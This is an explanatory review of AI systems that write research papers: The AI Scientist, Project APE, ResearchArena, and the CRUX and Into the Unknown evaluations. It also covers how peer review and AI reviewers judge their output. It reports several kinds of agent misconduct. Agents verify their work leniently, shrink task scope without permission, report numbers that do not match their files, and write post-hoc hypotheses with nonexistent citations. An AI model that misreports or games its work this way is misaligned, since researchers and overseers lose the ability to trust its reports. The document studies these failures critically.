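The judges read only the text, which makes the high marks for rigour doubtful. They gave the agents 9.32 for matching claims to evidence, while reviewers at the agents' own journal, who could also run the code, flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions. Maier reports that the researchers tested 21 set-ups of text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, and all failed this basic check. The human lead of 0.4 points on novelty is therefore weak evidence by itself. But the real gap is larger if these judges share the preference for machine-written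 questions that Sinhahajari and colleagues found.

A second comparison found a much wider gap. It looked at what studies contributed to continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without it losing old skills. Of the agents' 125 studies, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with about 90% of 166 human papers (Times Higher Education gives 89%). The share that proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method was 11% for the agents' studies and 76% for the human papers. Most of the agents' studies instead diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agent had built.

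Counting contributions is more concrete than scoring novelty out of 10, but major conferences had accepted all 166 of the human papers, and conference reviewers favour new methods that beat old ones. A random sample of human preprints would probably have had a lower share of new methods. The agents also had less reason to propose methods, since a well-documented negative result earned them equal credit.

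Even so, selection and incentives may not explain the whole difference. Where agents and humans had studied the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Working in a large group didn't reliably broaden the agents' search. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of trying something else.

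## Systems that write complete papers, and what peer review says about them

The 936 agents worked in large groups and had their own journal, but a more common design is a single pipeline that takes a broad topic and returns a finished manuscript. Developers have built several of these pipelines, and some cite peer review as evidence that the papers are good. The best documented is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Canada and Britain. In 2025, one of its papers scored high enough to get into a workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

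### The AI Scientist, stage by stage

The AI Scientist has two versions. The first, from 2024, proposes variations on working code that a person has written, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The second, introduced in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), writes its own code, so nobody has to prepare code for each new topic. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both versions. A run has six stages.

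1. The system writes short research proposals on the topic, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments.
2. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards proposals that are too close to existing work.
3. It writes code, runs the experiments and takes notes on the results.
4. It plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the figures for faults such as missing legends.
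5. It fills in a conference template section by section and searches the literature again, for up to 20 rounds, to find papers to cite.
6. A component called the Automated Reviewer scores the finished paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

The second version runs its experiments as a tree search. Each node is a plan with a program that carries it out. If the program crashes or the figures have faults, the system marks the node as buggy. It then chooses several nodes to work on next, some buggy ones to repair and others that a language model rates as the most promising. The search goes through four phases: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best node from each phase is the starting point for the next.

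In one run, the system looked for ways to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts. Its first program created handwritten digits whose colour revealed the answer. Later programs fixed a crash, balanced the colours across the digits, and added photographs of faces and birds. In the last phase, the system varied parts of its method, such as how strongly it penalised the shortcut.

The system reruns its best experiments with different random seeds, which shows whether the results are stable. But it chose those experiments partly for their scores, so the results may still look better than they would on new data.

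A run of the second version takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, put the cost of a paper at about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

### Three submissions to one workshop

The developers tested the second version on a workshop at ICLR 2025 called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and unexpected results. They had permission from the organisers and approval from an ethics board. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones.

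The developers submitted three papers. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the acceptance threshold and placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to before the review began.

Nobody edited the code, results or text, but people did choose what to submit. Yamada and colleagues had the system produce about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme, then changed the prompt to favour practical applications and got about 20 more. They picked three ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would. The one-in-three success rate therefore applies to papers that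 people had already selected, and the rate for unselected papers is probably lower.

#### The paper that passed

The successful paper tests a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalizes large changes in the network's internal representation from one input step to the next during training. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. This suited a workshop on negative results, and the reviewers praised the paper for explaining the failure clearly.

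The original idea included two standard test sets for this problem, as well as machine translation and questions about geography, but the finished paper used only artificial arithmetic expressions. The reviewers' main criticism was that the paper needed more tasks and more kinds of network. The system had planned some of this work but had not done it.

In one published review, the reviewer gave the paper a 7 and reported being confident in the assessment, but misunderstood the method. The reviewer described a penalty on the network's hidden state (its running memory), when the penalty applied to the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each symbol). Yamada and colleagues found that the paper described the penalty unclearly and that readers might make this mistake. In the other published review, the reviewer gave a 6 and reported a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's scale meant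 that the reviewer had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

The reviewers also could not tell from the text that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. Yamada and colleagues found the overlap in the code. The developers judged this paper good enough for a workshop but none of the three good enough for the main conference.

#### Zochi's conference paper

A second company, Intology, says that a paper by its system Zochi passed review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which have a higher bar than a workshop. But Scientific American reports that people verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. The acceptance therefore reflects their work as well as Zochi's, because verification can remove errors that a reviewer might have caught, and a good reply to a criticism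 can raise a score.

### Policy papers in a tournament

The AI Scientist studies machine learning, where it can generate its own evidence by running experiments. Project APE, whose economics papers did better on crowded topics in Zampa's analysis, has to find evidence in public data about policies that governments have already tried. Most policies are never rigorously evaluated, and the project's developers at the University of Zurich want to know whether agents could evaluate more of them.

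According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 generates ideas, downloads data, writes the analysis in R, and drafts and revises the paper. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, review drafts, audit the code and judge the results, and no model evaluates its own work. The system also checks that the code runs and that its output matches the paper. *Project APE* (2026), a catalogue entry, notes that the developers still warn against using the papers to make policy.

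The papers then compete with articles from two leading economics journals. A language model reads two papers without knowing which is machine-written and picks the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turns the results into an estimate of each paper's quality, μ, and a measure of the uncertainty, σ. Papers are in order of

μ − 3σ

so that a paper can't reach the top through a few lucky wins. In April 2026 the human papers averaged 27.8 on this measure and the agents' papers 12.3, in Zampa's data.

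*An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (Big Muddy blog, 2026) reports that the agents had a 3.5% win rate against human papers in February 2026. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that the human papers won 82.9% of their match-ups in April, which would leave about 17% for the agents. The project had replaced its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the meantime, so the increase could come from better papers, a more lenient judge or both.

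#### Ideas and execution

Li tried to find out why the human papers win. To rate the ideas alone, Li had a language model condense each paper's question, research design and claimed contribution into 120 to 150 words. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, then estimated how likely each idea was to meet a top journal's standard. The average estimate was 47.1% for 41 human papers and 16.5% for 912 papers by agents. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also rated how well each paper carried out its idea, and the human papers averaged 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the agents' papers.

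Li expressed both gaps in standard deviations, 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, and divided 2.23 by their sum to conclude that ideas account for about 71% of the difference. This figure is rough because it depends on how precisely two quite different instruments measure quality. The models that rated the ideas had been trained to predict which journals publish a study, and every human paper in the sample came from a leading journal, so the ratings may reflect the kind of topic those journals publish as well as the quality of the idea.

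The agents' reliance on one method supports the view that their ideas are narrow. They used difference-in-differences in 74% of their papers, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed elsewhere. Li suggests that the agents used it so often partly because their pipeline searches for policy changes that suit it. Within execution, the agents were furthest behind humans in explaining why an effect occurs, and about level with them on robustness checks, which follow a more standard procedure. Only seven of the agents' 912 papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

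### One finding, four theories

The clearest example of novel-seeming research comes from finance, where language models wrote hundreds of papers around results that were already complete. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, began with company accounts and looked for numbers that predict which shares will do well. They did this part with conventional software, which tested candidates in large numbers and discarded most of them:

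| Stage of the search | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| All combinations of accounting items | 31,460 |
| Distinct, with enough companies and 30 years of data | 17,074 |
| Significant difference in returns across ten groups of shares | 7,102 |
| Still significant across five groups | 1,249 |
| Still significant with less weight on small companies | 640 |
| Still significant after adjusting for six known factors | 183 |
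| Still robust beside similar published predictors | 96 |

GPT-3.5 then named each predictor. It called the ratio of a company's current assets to its earnings, for example, "Operating Liquidity Margin". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three complete papers about each predictor, 288 in all, each with a different economic explanation for the same numbers. The version of the study published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* has 95 predictors and four papers on each. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 wrote these 380 papers and that the whole process took about 12 hours.

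The model wrote four papers on each predictor. In one, it explained the pattern by the slow spread of information among investors, in another by how companies invest and produce, and in a third by the risks consumers face. In the fourth, it could choose any theory, according to Novy-Marx and Velikov's online materials for the project. These theories have different implications. If information spreads slowly, for instance, an investor may be able to profit from other people's delay, but if the higher returns are a reward for risk, the profit comes with a danger of loss.

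Read alone, each paper presents a hypothesis, a test and a result that confirms the hypothesis. Reading all four shows that the result didn't test any of the theories, because the model already had the result when it wrote each hypothesis. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and Novy-Marx and Velikov listed the papers under the invented author I. M. Harking. Rerunning the code wouldn't expose the problem, since the numbers are real. A literature search might not either, because the predictors and their names are new.

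Some of the predictors may also be flukes. If none of the 17,074 candidates had any predictive power, about 850 would still pass a single test at the 5% level. The later tests are stricter, but they use the same history of share prices, so a candidate that passes one test by chance is more likely to pass the next.

Novy-Marx and Velikov suggest judging a theory partly by whether it makes new predictions that prove correct, and giving more weight to data from outside the original sample. They also warn about citations. Each of the 288 papers cites Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four times, so if a search engine counted them all, Novy-Marx would gain at least 864 citations and Velikov at least 1,152. Some of the other works the papers cite don't exist.

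### ResearchArena and FARS

All these pipelines have specialised parts that someone had to design. FARS, a multi-agent system from the company Analemma, produced 100 papers in about 228 hours. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether ordinary coding agents could do as well with little more than short written guidelines.

In the ResearchArena test, three AI agents wrote papers in 13 fields of computer science, from computer vision to operating systems. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code, a similar agent from Moonshot AI, on K2.5. Each agent had to find an idea, run the experiments, write the paper and revise it. Three attempts per field gave 39 papers per agent, or 117 in total.

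Zhang and colleagues assessed the ResearchArena papers in two ways before inspecting them personally. In the first assessment, an AI system called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the manuscript. The researchers also ran it on 102 FARS papers and on 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. In the second, all three coding agents reviewed each ResearchArena paper with access to its code and logs. Both assessments scored papers from 0 to 10.

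| Papers | Manuscript only | Manuscript-only reviews that favoured acceptance | With code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | – |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.59 |
| ICLR, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | – |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% | – |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

Claude Code's papers scored slightly higher on average than the 5.42 that a typical ICLR submission would score. But the text of the same reviews favoured accepting only 41% of them, a smaller share than for the human papers that ICLR had rejected. The reviewer doesn't give a formal verdict, so Zhang and colleagues inferred one from each review, sometimes from its tone.

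The AI reviewer's scores also hardly separate good papers from bad ones. Accepted and rejected ICLR papers were 0.25 points apart in its scores, compared with 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores. This comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because ICLR used their scores to decide which papers to accept. Still, a 0.25-point gap is too small for the AI reviewer's scores to show that Claude Code's papers are as good as the average submission.

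Scores for all three agents fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points when the reviewers could open the code and logs. Part of the fall may be due to the change of reviewers. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7, according to Zhang and colleagues' website. These differences are larger than the fall, so a panel with different members could have made the fall much larger or removed it.

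Pairs of researchers then inspected every paper along with its files. They found reported numbers that didn't match the saved results, among other problems, and concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. They knew the papers were machine-written, which could have made them harsher, but they focused on faults that others can check against the files, such as a missing experiment.

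A paper's appearance can be a poor guide to its quality. Kimi Code presented 79% of its papers as new methods, often with an acronym as the name, and used the most equations of the three agents, but it had the lowest scores in both assessments. Codex wrote mostly cautious studies, many of them labelled as pilots. Its results were more reliable, but its experiments were often too small to show much. When Codex was given eight newer GPUs instead of one, its average score in the machine learning fields fell from 4.51 to 4.26, which suggests that the design of the experiments was the weak point.

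Zhang and colleagues put the cost of ResearchArena at about $9 per paper, compared with about $1,040 per paper, or $104,000 in total, for FARS. Their website gives the FARS total as $186,000. The ResearchArena figure is low partly because at least some of its agents ran on flat-rate subscriptions, so the comparison reflects prices more than how much computing each system needed.

### What an acceptance shows

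One of three papers by The AI Scientist passed peer review at a workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, at least one would get in 97% of the time. If each had only a 30% chance, at least one would still get in 66% of the time. The result shows that the system can write a passable workshop paper, but its papers could still be well below the workshop's average.

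Failed submissions matter for the same reason that unreported statistical tests do. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance and its developer submits 20, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be accepted. At $140 or less per paper, 20 submissions are affordable. The AI Scientist's developers avoided this problem by reporting all three results and stating that they had submitted nowhere else. The Autoscience Institute says that ICLR workshops accepted papers by its system even earlier, but this claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the system's papers the workshops rejected.

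#### Disagreement between human reviewers

Acceptance also depends on who reviews the paper. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, the committees agreed on 73% of the papers, but much of that agreement was on rejections. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 52% of the time.

The decisions weren't random, though. A paper that one committee accepted had a 48% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with only 17% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Acceptance at a selective conference is therefore some evidence of quality, though limited, and a single workshop acceptance is weaker evidence.

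#### AI reviewers

Lu and colleagues used this experiment as the standard for their Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five reviews of a paper and then combines them into a decision. They compared its decisions with ICLR's own, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: how often the reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted, and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. On papers from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training, it scored 66%, the same as the human committees at NeurIPS. But the equal scores hide opposite kinds of error:

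| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted, of papers with an official acceptance | 48% | 83% |
| Share accepted, of papers with an official rejection | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

For the human row, the "official" decision is the other committee's. The Automated Reviewer accepts about three times as many of the rejected papers as a human committee does. If most machine-written papers are weak, a reviewer this lenient will accept many of them. Lu and colleagues also found that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it used newer models. The trend is plausible, but the scores come from the same reviewer, which can't determine from the manuscript whether the experiments are sound.

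AI reviewers disagree with one another too. In 2025 Stanford hosted Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were the authors and three AI systems reviewed the submissions alongside some human reviewers. *Research Analysis* (2026) counts 830 reviews of 315 papers. A blog post by the same analyst, *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, compares the three systems to film critics who give the same film two, four and six stars. The analyst used AI tools for most of this work, but the reviews are public, so others can check it.

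Other comparisons have found gaps just as large. In one, AI reviewers gave a set of papers 6.1 and human reviewers gave them 3.8. In another, language models judged between 13.64% and 81.82% of machine-written papers comparable to human work, depending on the model. A developer could therefore make a system look much better or worse by choosing the judge, so a score from an AI reviewer means little unless the same reviewer has also scored human papers of known quality.

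Language models have also made good writing a weaker sign of good research. Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that clumsy prose tends to go with weaker research in papers people wrote themselves. De Vaan and colleagues found the reverse when authors use language models. In those papers, complex and polished writing often accompanies work that journals don't publish. Reviewers who used to save time by rejecting badly written papers now have to examine the research itself, and they have more papers to read.

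### How conferences are responding

ICLR doesn't allow purely AI-written papers at its main conference and requires authors to explain how they used AI. Yanan Sui, who chaired its 2026 workshops, told Scientific American that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect machine-written work. The rules therefore depend mostly on authors' honesty. Sakana AI watermarks its system's papers and recommends that others do the same, but a developer who wants to hide a paper's origin can leave the watermark out.

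In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's 2027 rules let authors and reviewers use AI and don't require anyone to detect it. But nobody may submit more than five papers, the submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

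The cap limits how many attempts one person can make, and the public list makes failed submissions visible, so a developer can no longer report one success and hide the rest. The video tests whether an author can explain the proof. An author who can has probably read and understood it, but may still have missed an error, so reviewers still have to check the proof.

The number of submissions to check has roughly doubled, even with a limit of five papers per author. The two previous conferences drew about 800 each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. AI is a likely cause, since it had recently helped solve several of the field's famous problems, but a change of rules can also affect who submits.

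## What experts find when they check the whole package

Conference reviewers mostly read the manuscript, and they see only the papers a developer chose to submit. In 2026, two groups of researchers set up stricter tests. They gave agents research questions with no published answer and judged the resulting papers by the standards of scientists who had worked on or proposed those questions.

### Papers graded by people who had studied the same question

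*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. Researchers with an unpublished paper give an agent its central question but withhold their findings. The agent works on the question and writes its own paper, which the researchers grade as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

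The CRUX project used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which would let developers measure and combine them. The other concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new records differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, stays silent when the data change without hurting accuracy, and makes use of a distinctive feature of how such models work.

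Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, further credit for GPUs, and full web access. The graders rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
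| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

These are the two lowest overall scores on the scale, and both graders were confident. A rejection alone would mean little, since top conferences also reject most papers written by people.

#### One run from start to finish

The TabPFN agent began with six approaches. Within 14 hours it had tested them all, mostly by making artificial changes to the data, and dropped every one. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that the model's internal workings contain no useful warning signal, and it kept to that plan until the end.

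The agent carried out this plan competently. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the crashes to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. It rechecked its statistics after a test on a second model seemed to overturn its conclusion, and found an error. It put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject".

The agent stopped with three and a half hours left of the original five days. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another 24 hours, and it submitted its final draft two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer still rated the paper a weak reject, and the agent had 59% of its model credit left.

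The grader, Viet Nguyen, agreed that the signals the agent tried don't work. But the agent had inferred from a few failures that no signal could work, which Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also recommended an alarm based on changes in the model's confidence, which Nguyen thought largely repeated published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and only 0.60 on real ones.

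### Good engineering and weak judgement

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email and wrote code that regenerates every result. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. When collaborators were asked before the runs what would go wrong, nine of the 11 who answered expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

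The problems began when those hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five weaknesses. The first is poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. In the personality study, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model could score well by changing only its vocabulary. The grader, David Africa, also saw no principle behind the agent's choice of five traits.

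The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Their AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults that the graders later raised, including the hand-picked traits, but had listed them among many minor points. The agents needed to redesign their experiments, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose scores had barely differed between accepted and rejected papers in the ResearchArena study.

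A third weakness was that the agents didn't backtrack. They often reran an experiment or added a check, but neither abandoned its project and started again, even though they could start a subagent (a separate copy of the model) without the history of failed attempts.

The agents also managed their time and money badly. The agent in the personality study had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half the model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text written by people, who work much more slowly.

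Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the strongest reviewing tool available, a review that the researchers had bought for it.

The study's co-authors disagree about the cause. Some point to a lack of creativity, and others to faulty reasoning or fixation on an early conclusion. The test may also have contributed. It required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, so a negative-results paper was the easiest way to finish.

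#### A second model, and the limits of the test

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It did better at finding a dataset with a real change to test its alarm on, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contributed nothing new.

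Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team also acknowledge that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they can't explain why the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft either, or why the papers broke the page limit.

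The OpenClaw bug is a more serious complication because it forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The other agent restarted only five times and did little better, so the bug probably didn't determine the outcome. Both models are also several releases old as of December 2026, and the team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model.

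### Fifteen problems set by scientists

Shadow evaluations take days of an expert's time for each paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger scale by asking scientists to set their standards in advance. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The topics range from quantum computing to materials science, and as far as the scientists knew, none of the follow-ups had been published.

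One problem concerns SNAP, a model of the forces between atoms in a metal. The agent has to replace SNAP's hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings with one that a computer learns from data. The strongest result requires matching the old version's accuracy with half the training data, and showing similar reductions on three other metals. About half of the 15 problems have no such score to improve. For instance, the agent may have to find where a theory of plasma stops making correct predictions.

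The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a long specification that includes every condition for success. It has no deadline, and it gets eight powerful GPUs for the six problems that need them. When the agent stops, the software restarts it, up to five times, and asks whether the work is complete. Compared with CRUX, the agent has more guidance and less freedom, because the scientist has already chosen the direction.

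#### Three conditions and an all-or-nothing rule

A submission has to meet three conditions:

1. Integrity: the paper describes what the agent did, and its numbers match the records.
2. Completeness: the agent has delivered all the required files, such as training logs and a plan written before the final tests.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Each condition consists of yes-or-no requirements. For condition k, let

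pₖ = requirements met / requirements that apply

A submission is valid only if it meets every requirement under all three conditions, so missing one out of dozens makes it invalid.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. All of them failed on sufficiency, 134 failed on completeness, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers met at least 90% of the requirements for sufficiency.

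| Model | Integrity requirements met | Other requirements met | Papers passing integrity | Papers at least 90% sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.6% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
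| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The best agents look worse under the all-or-nothing rule than they do on individual requirements. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the judgments, and its totals work out at about 79 requirements per submission, 18 of them on integrity. If an agent had the same, independent chance of meeting each requirement, that chance would have to be about 99.1% for the agent to have an even chance of a valid submission. GPT-6 Astra's 83.6% on the non-integrity requirements is far below that. An agent can therefore do most of what the scientist asked and still be expected to produce no valid papers.

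A paper passes only if it meets all 18 integrity requirements, so misses compound, as they do when an agent has to restore several missing functions. An agent that meets 65% of the requirements, roughly Opus 4.8's rate, would almost never pass, while one that meets 90%, roughly Opus 5.5's rate, would pass about 15% of the time. Their counts of passing papers, 0 and 4, therefore don't show how much Opus 4.8 got right.

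Some missed requirements are minor. In 128 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, which may have little bearing on the science. More seriously, the judge found unmet method requirements in 120 submissions and inadequate analysis in 104, and 83 missed the scientist's scientific targets.

#### How the agents fell short

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs to see how the work went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its script for launching the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but gave it the script's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete, although four others in the plan had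 never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

In 34 runs, the agent recognised a problem but wrote it up as a limitation when it should have tried to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on the SNAP problem. Its method beat the old one in one test, but it did worse than the old one when trained on all the data, missed the target for saving data, and did worse on all three other metals. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper. Reporting the failures was honest, and a researcher may have good reason to stop, but the scientist had asked for a method that works.

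In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission, by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same behavior in their two runs, which makes it less likely that either study's set-up caused it.

These counts probably describe the older models. Lee and colleagues drew the 64 runs from 105 submissions, but the final benchmark has 135. An earlier set of seven agents with 15 papers each would account for the 105, and some passages of the paper still describe that set. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol is the only agent to pass the integrity check, which contradicts the main results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that met the most requirements, appear to have been added later, so the log analysis may not apply to them.

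When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, longer runs didn't produce higher-scoring papers than shorter ones. Median working time per problem differed widely between agents, at 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that stops early may still miss a good result.

### GPT-6 Astra as contestant and judge

GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions in *Into the Unknown* and was also the highest-scoring model tested. It graded each submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four runs. Repeating the grading reduces random errors but would not remove any consistent bias toward its own work.

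Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists, who each read three papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had followed the proposed direction. The requirements covered 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists would raise as reviewers, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 80% of those. It agreed with them 69% of the time on scientific quality and impact.

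The judge finds most of the real faults, but because this comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it doesn't measure how often the judge reports a fault that isn't there. The papers also came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is lenient towards its own papers.

As a better check on favouritism, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same requirements. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight ones third, so GPT-6 Astra's preference for its own company's models is unlikely to explain that order. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every group. The gap was largest for Anthropic's agents, although that could be due to chance.

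A different judge might therefore have failed noticeably fewer than 114 papers. The finding that no papers were valid is more reliable, because every submission also failed on sufficiency and nearly every one failed on completeness.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An integrity failure can mean the agent invented a result or described a real one carelessly. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of 211 reported results, 158 matched the right entry in the agent's files, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and six were missing. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are real numbers in the wrong place.

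One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new quantum method, but that value came from the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported a computing overhead of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented either, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

These errors are hard to catch by searching the files for the reported number, because the files contain so many numbers. A simple search found a match for 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. With ten decoys it calculates

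p = (1 + decoys that fit at least as well as the real number) / 11

and certifies the number only if p is at most 0.1, which means that no decoy fits as well. The fit must also be reasonably close. For example, one paper gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a results file under a label for the same entropy, and none of the decoys fitted as well. In another paper, an "encoder result" of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a setting, so the program did not certify it.

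People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it left out were sound. An auditor could use it to reduce the number of results to check by hand, but treating the uncertified results as false would wrongly accuse many authors.

The program's results also differ from the official judge's for Claude Opus 5.5. The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and only 14% in Opus 5.5's, although the judge had rated Opus 5.5's integrity slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other six agents ranged from 8% to 17%. The judge checks the source of only two or three main numbers per paper, so Opus 5.5 may report its main results correctly and be careless with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the program may also have trouble with sentences that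 contain many numbers.

### Older systems that invented results

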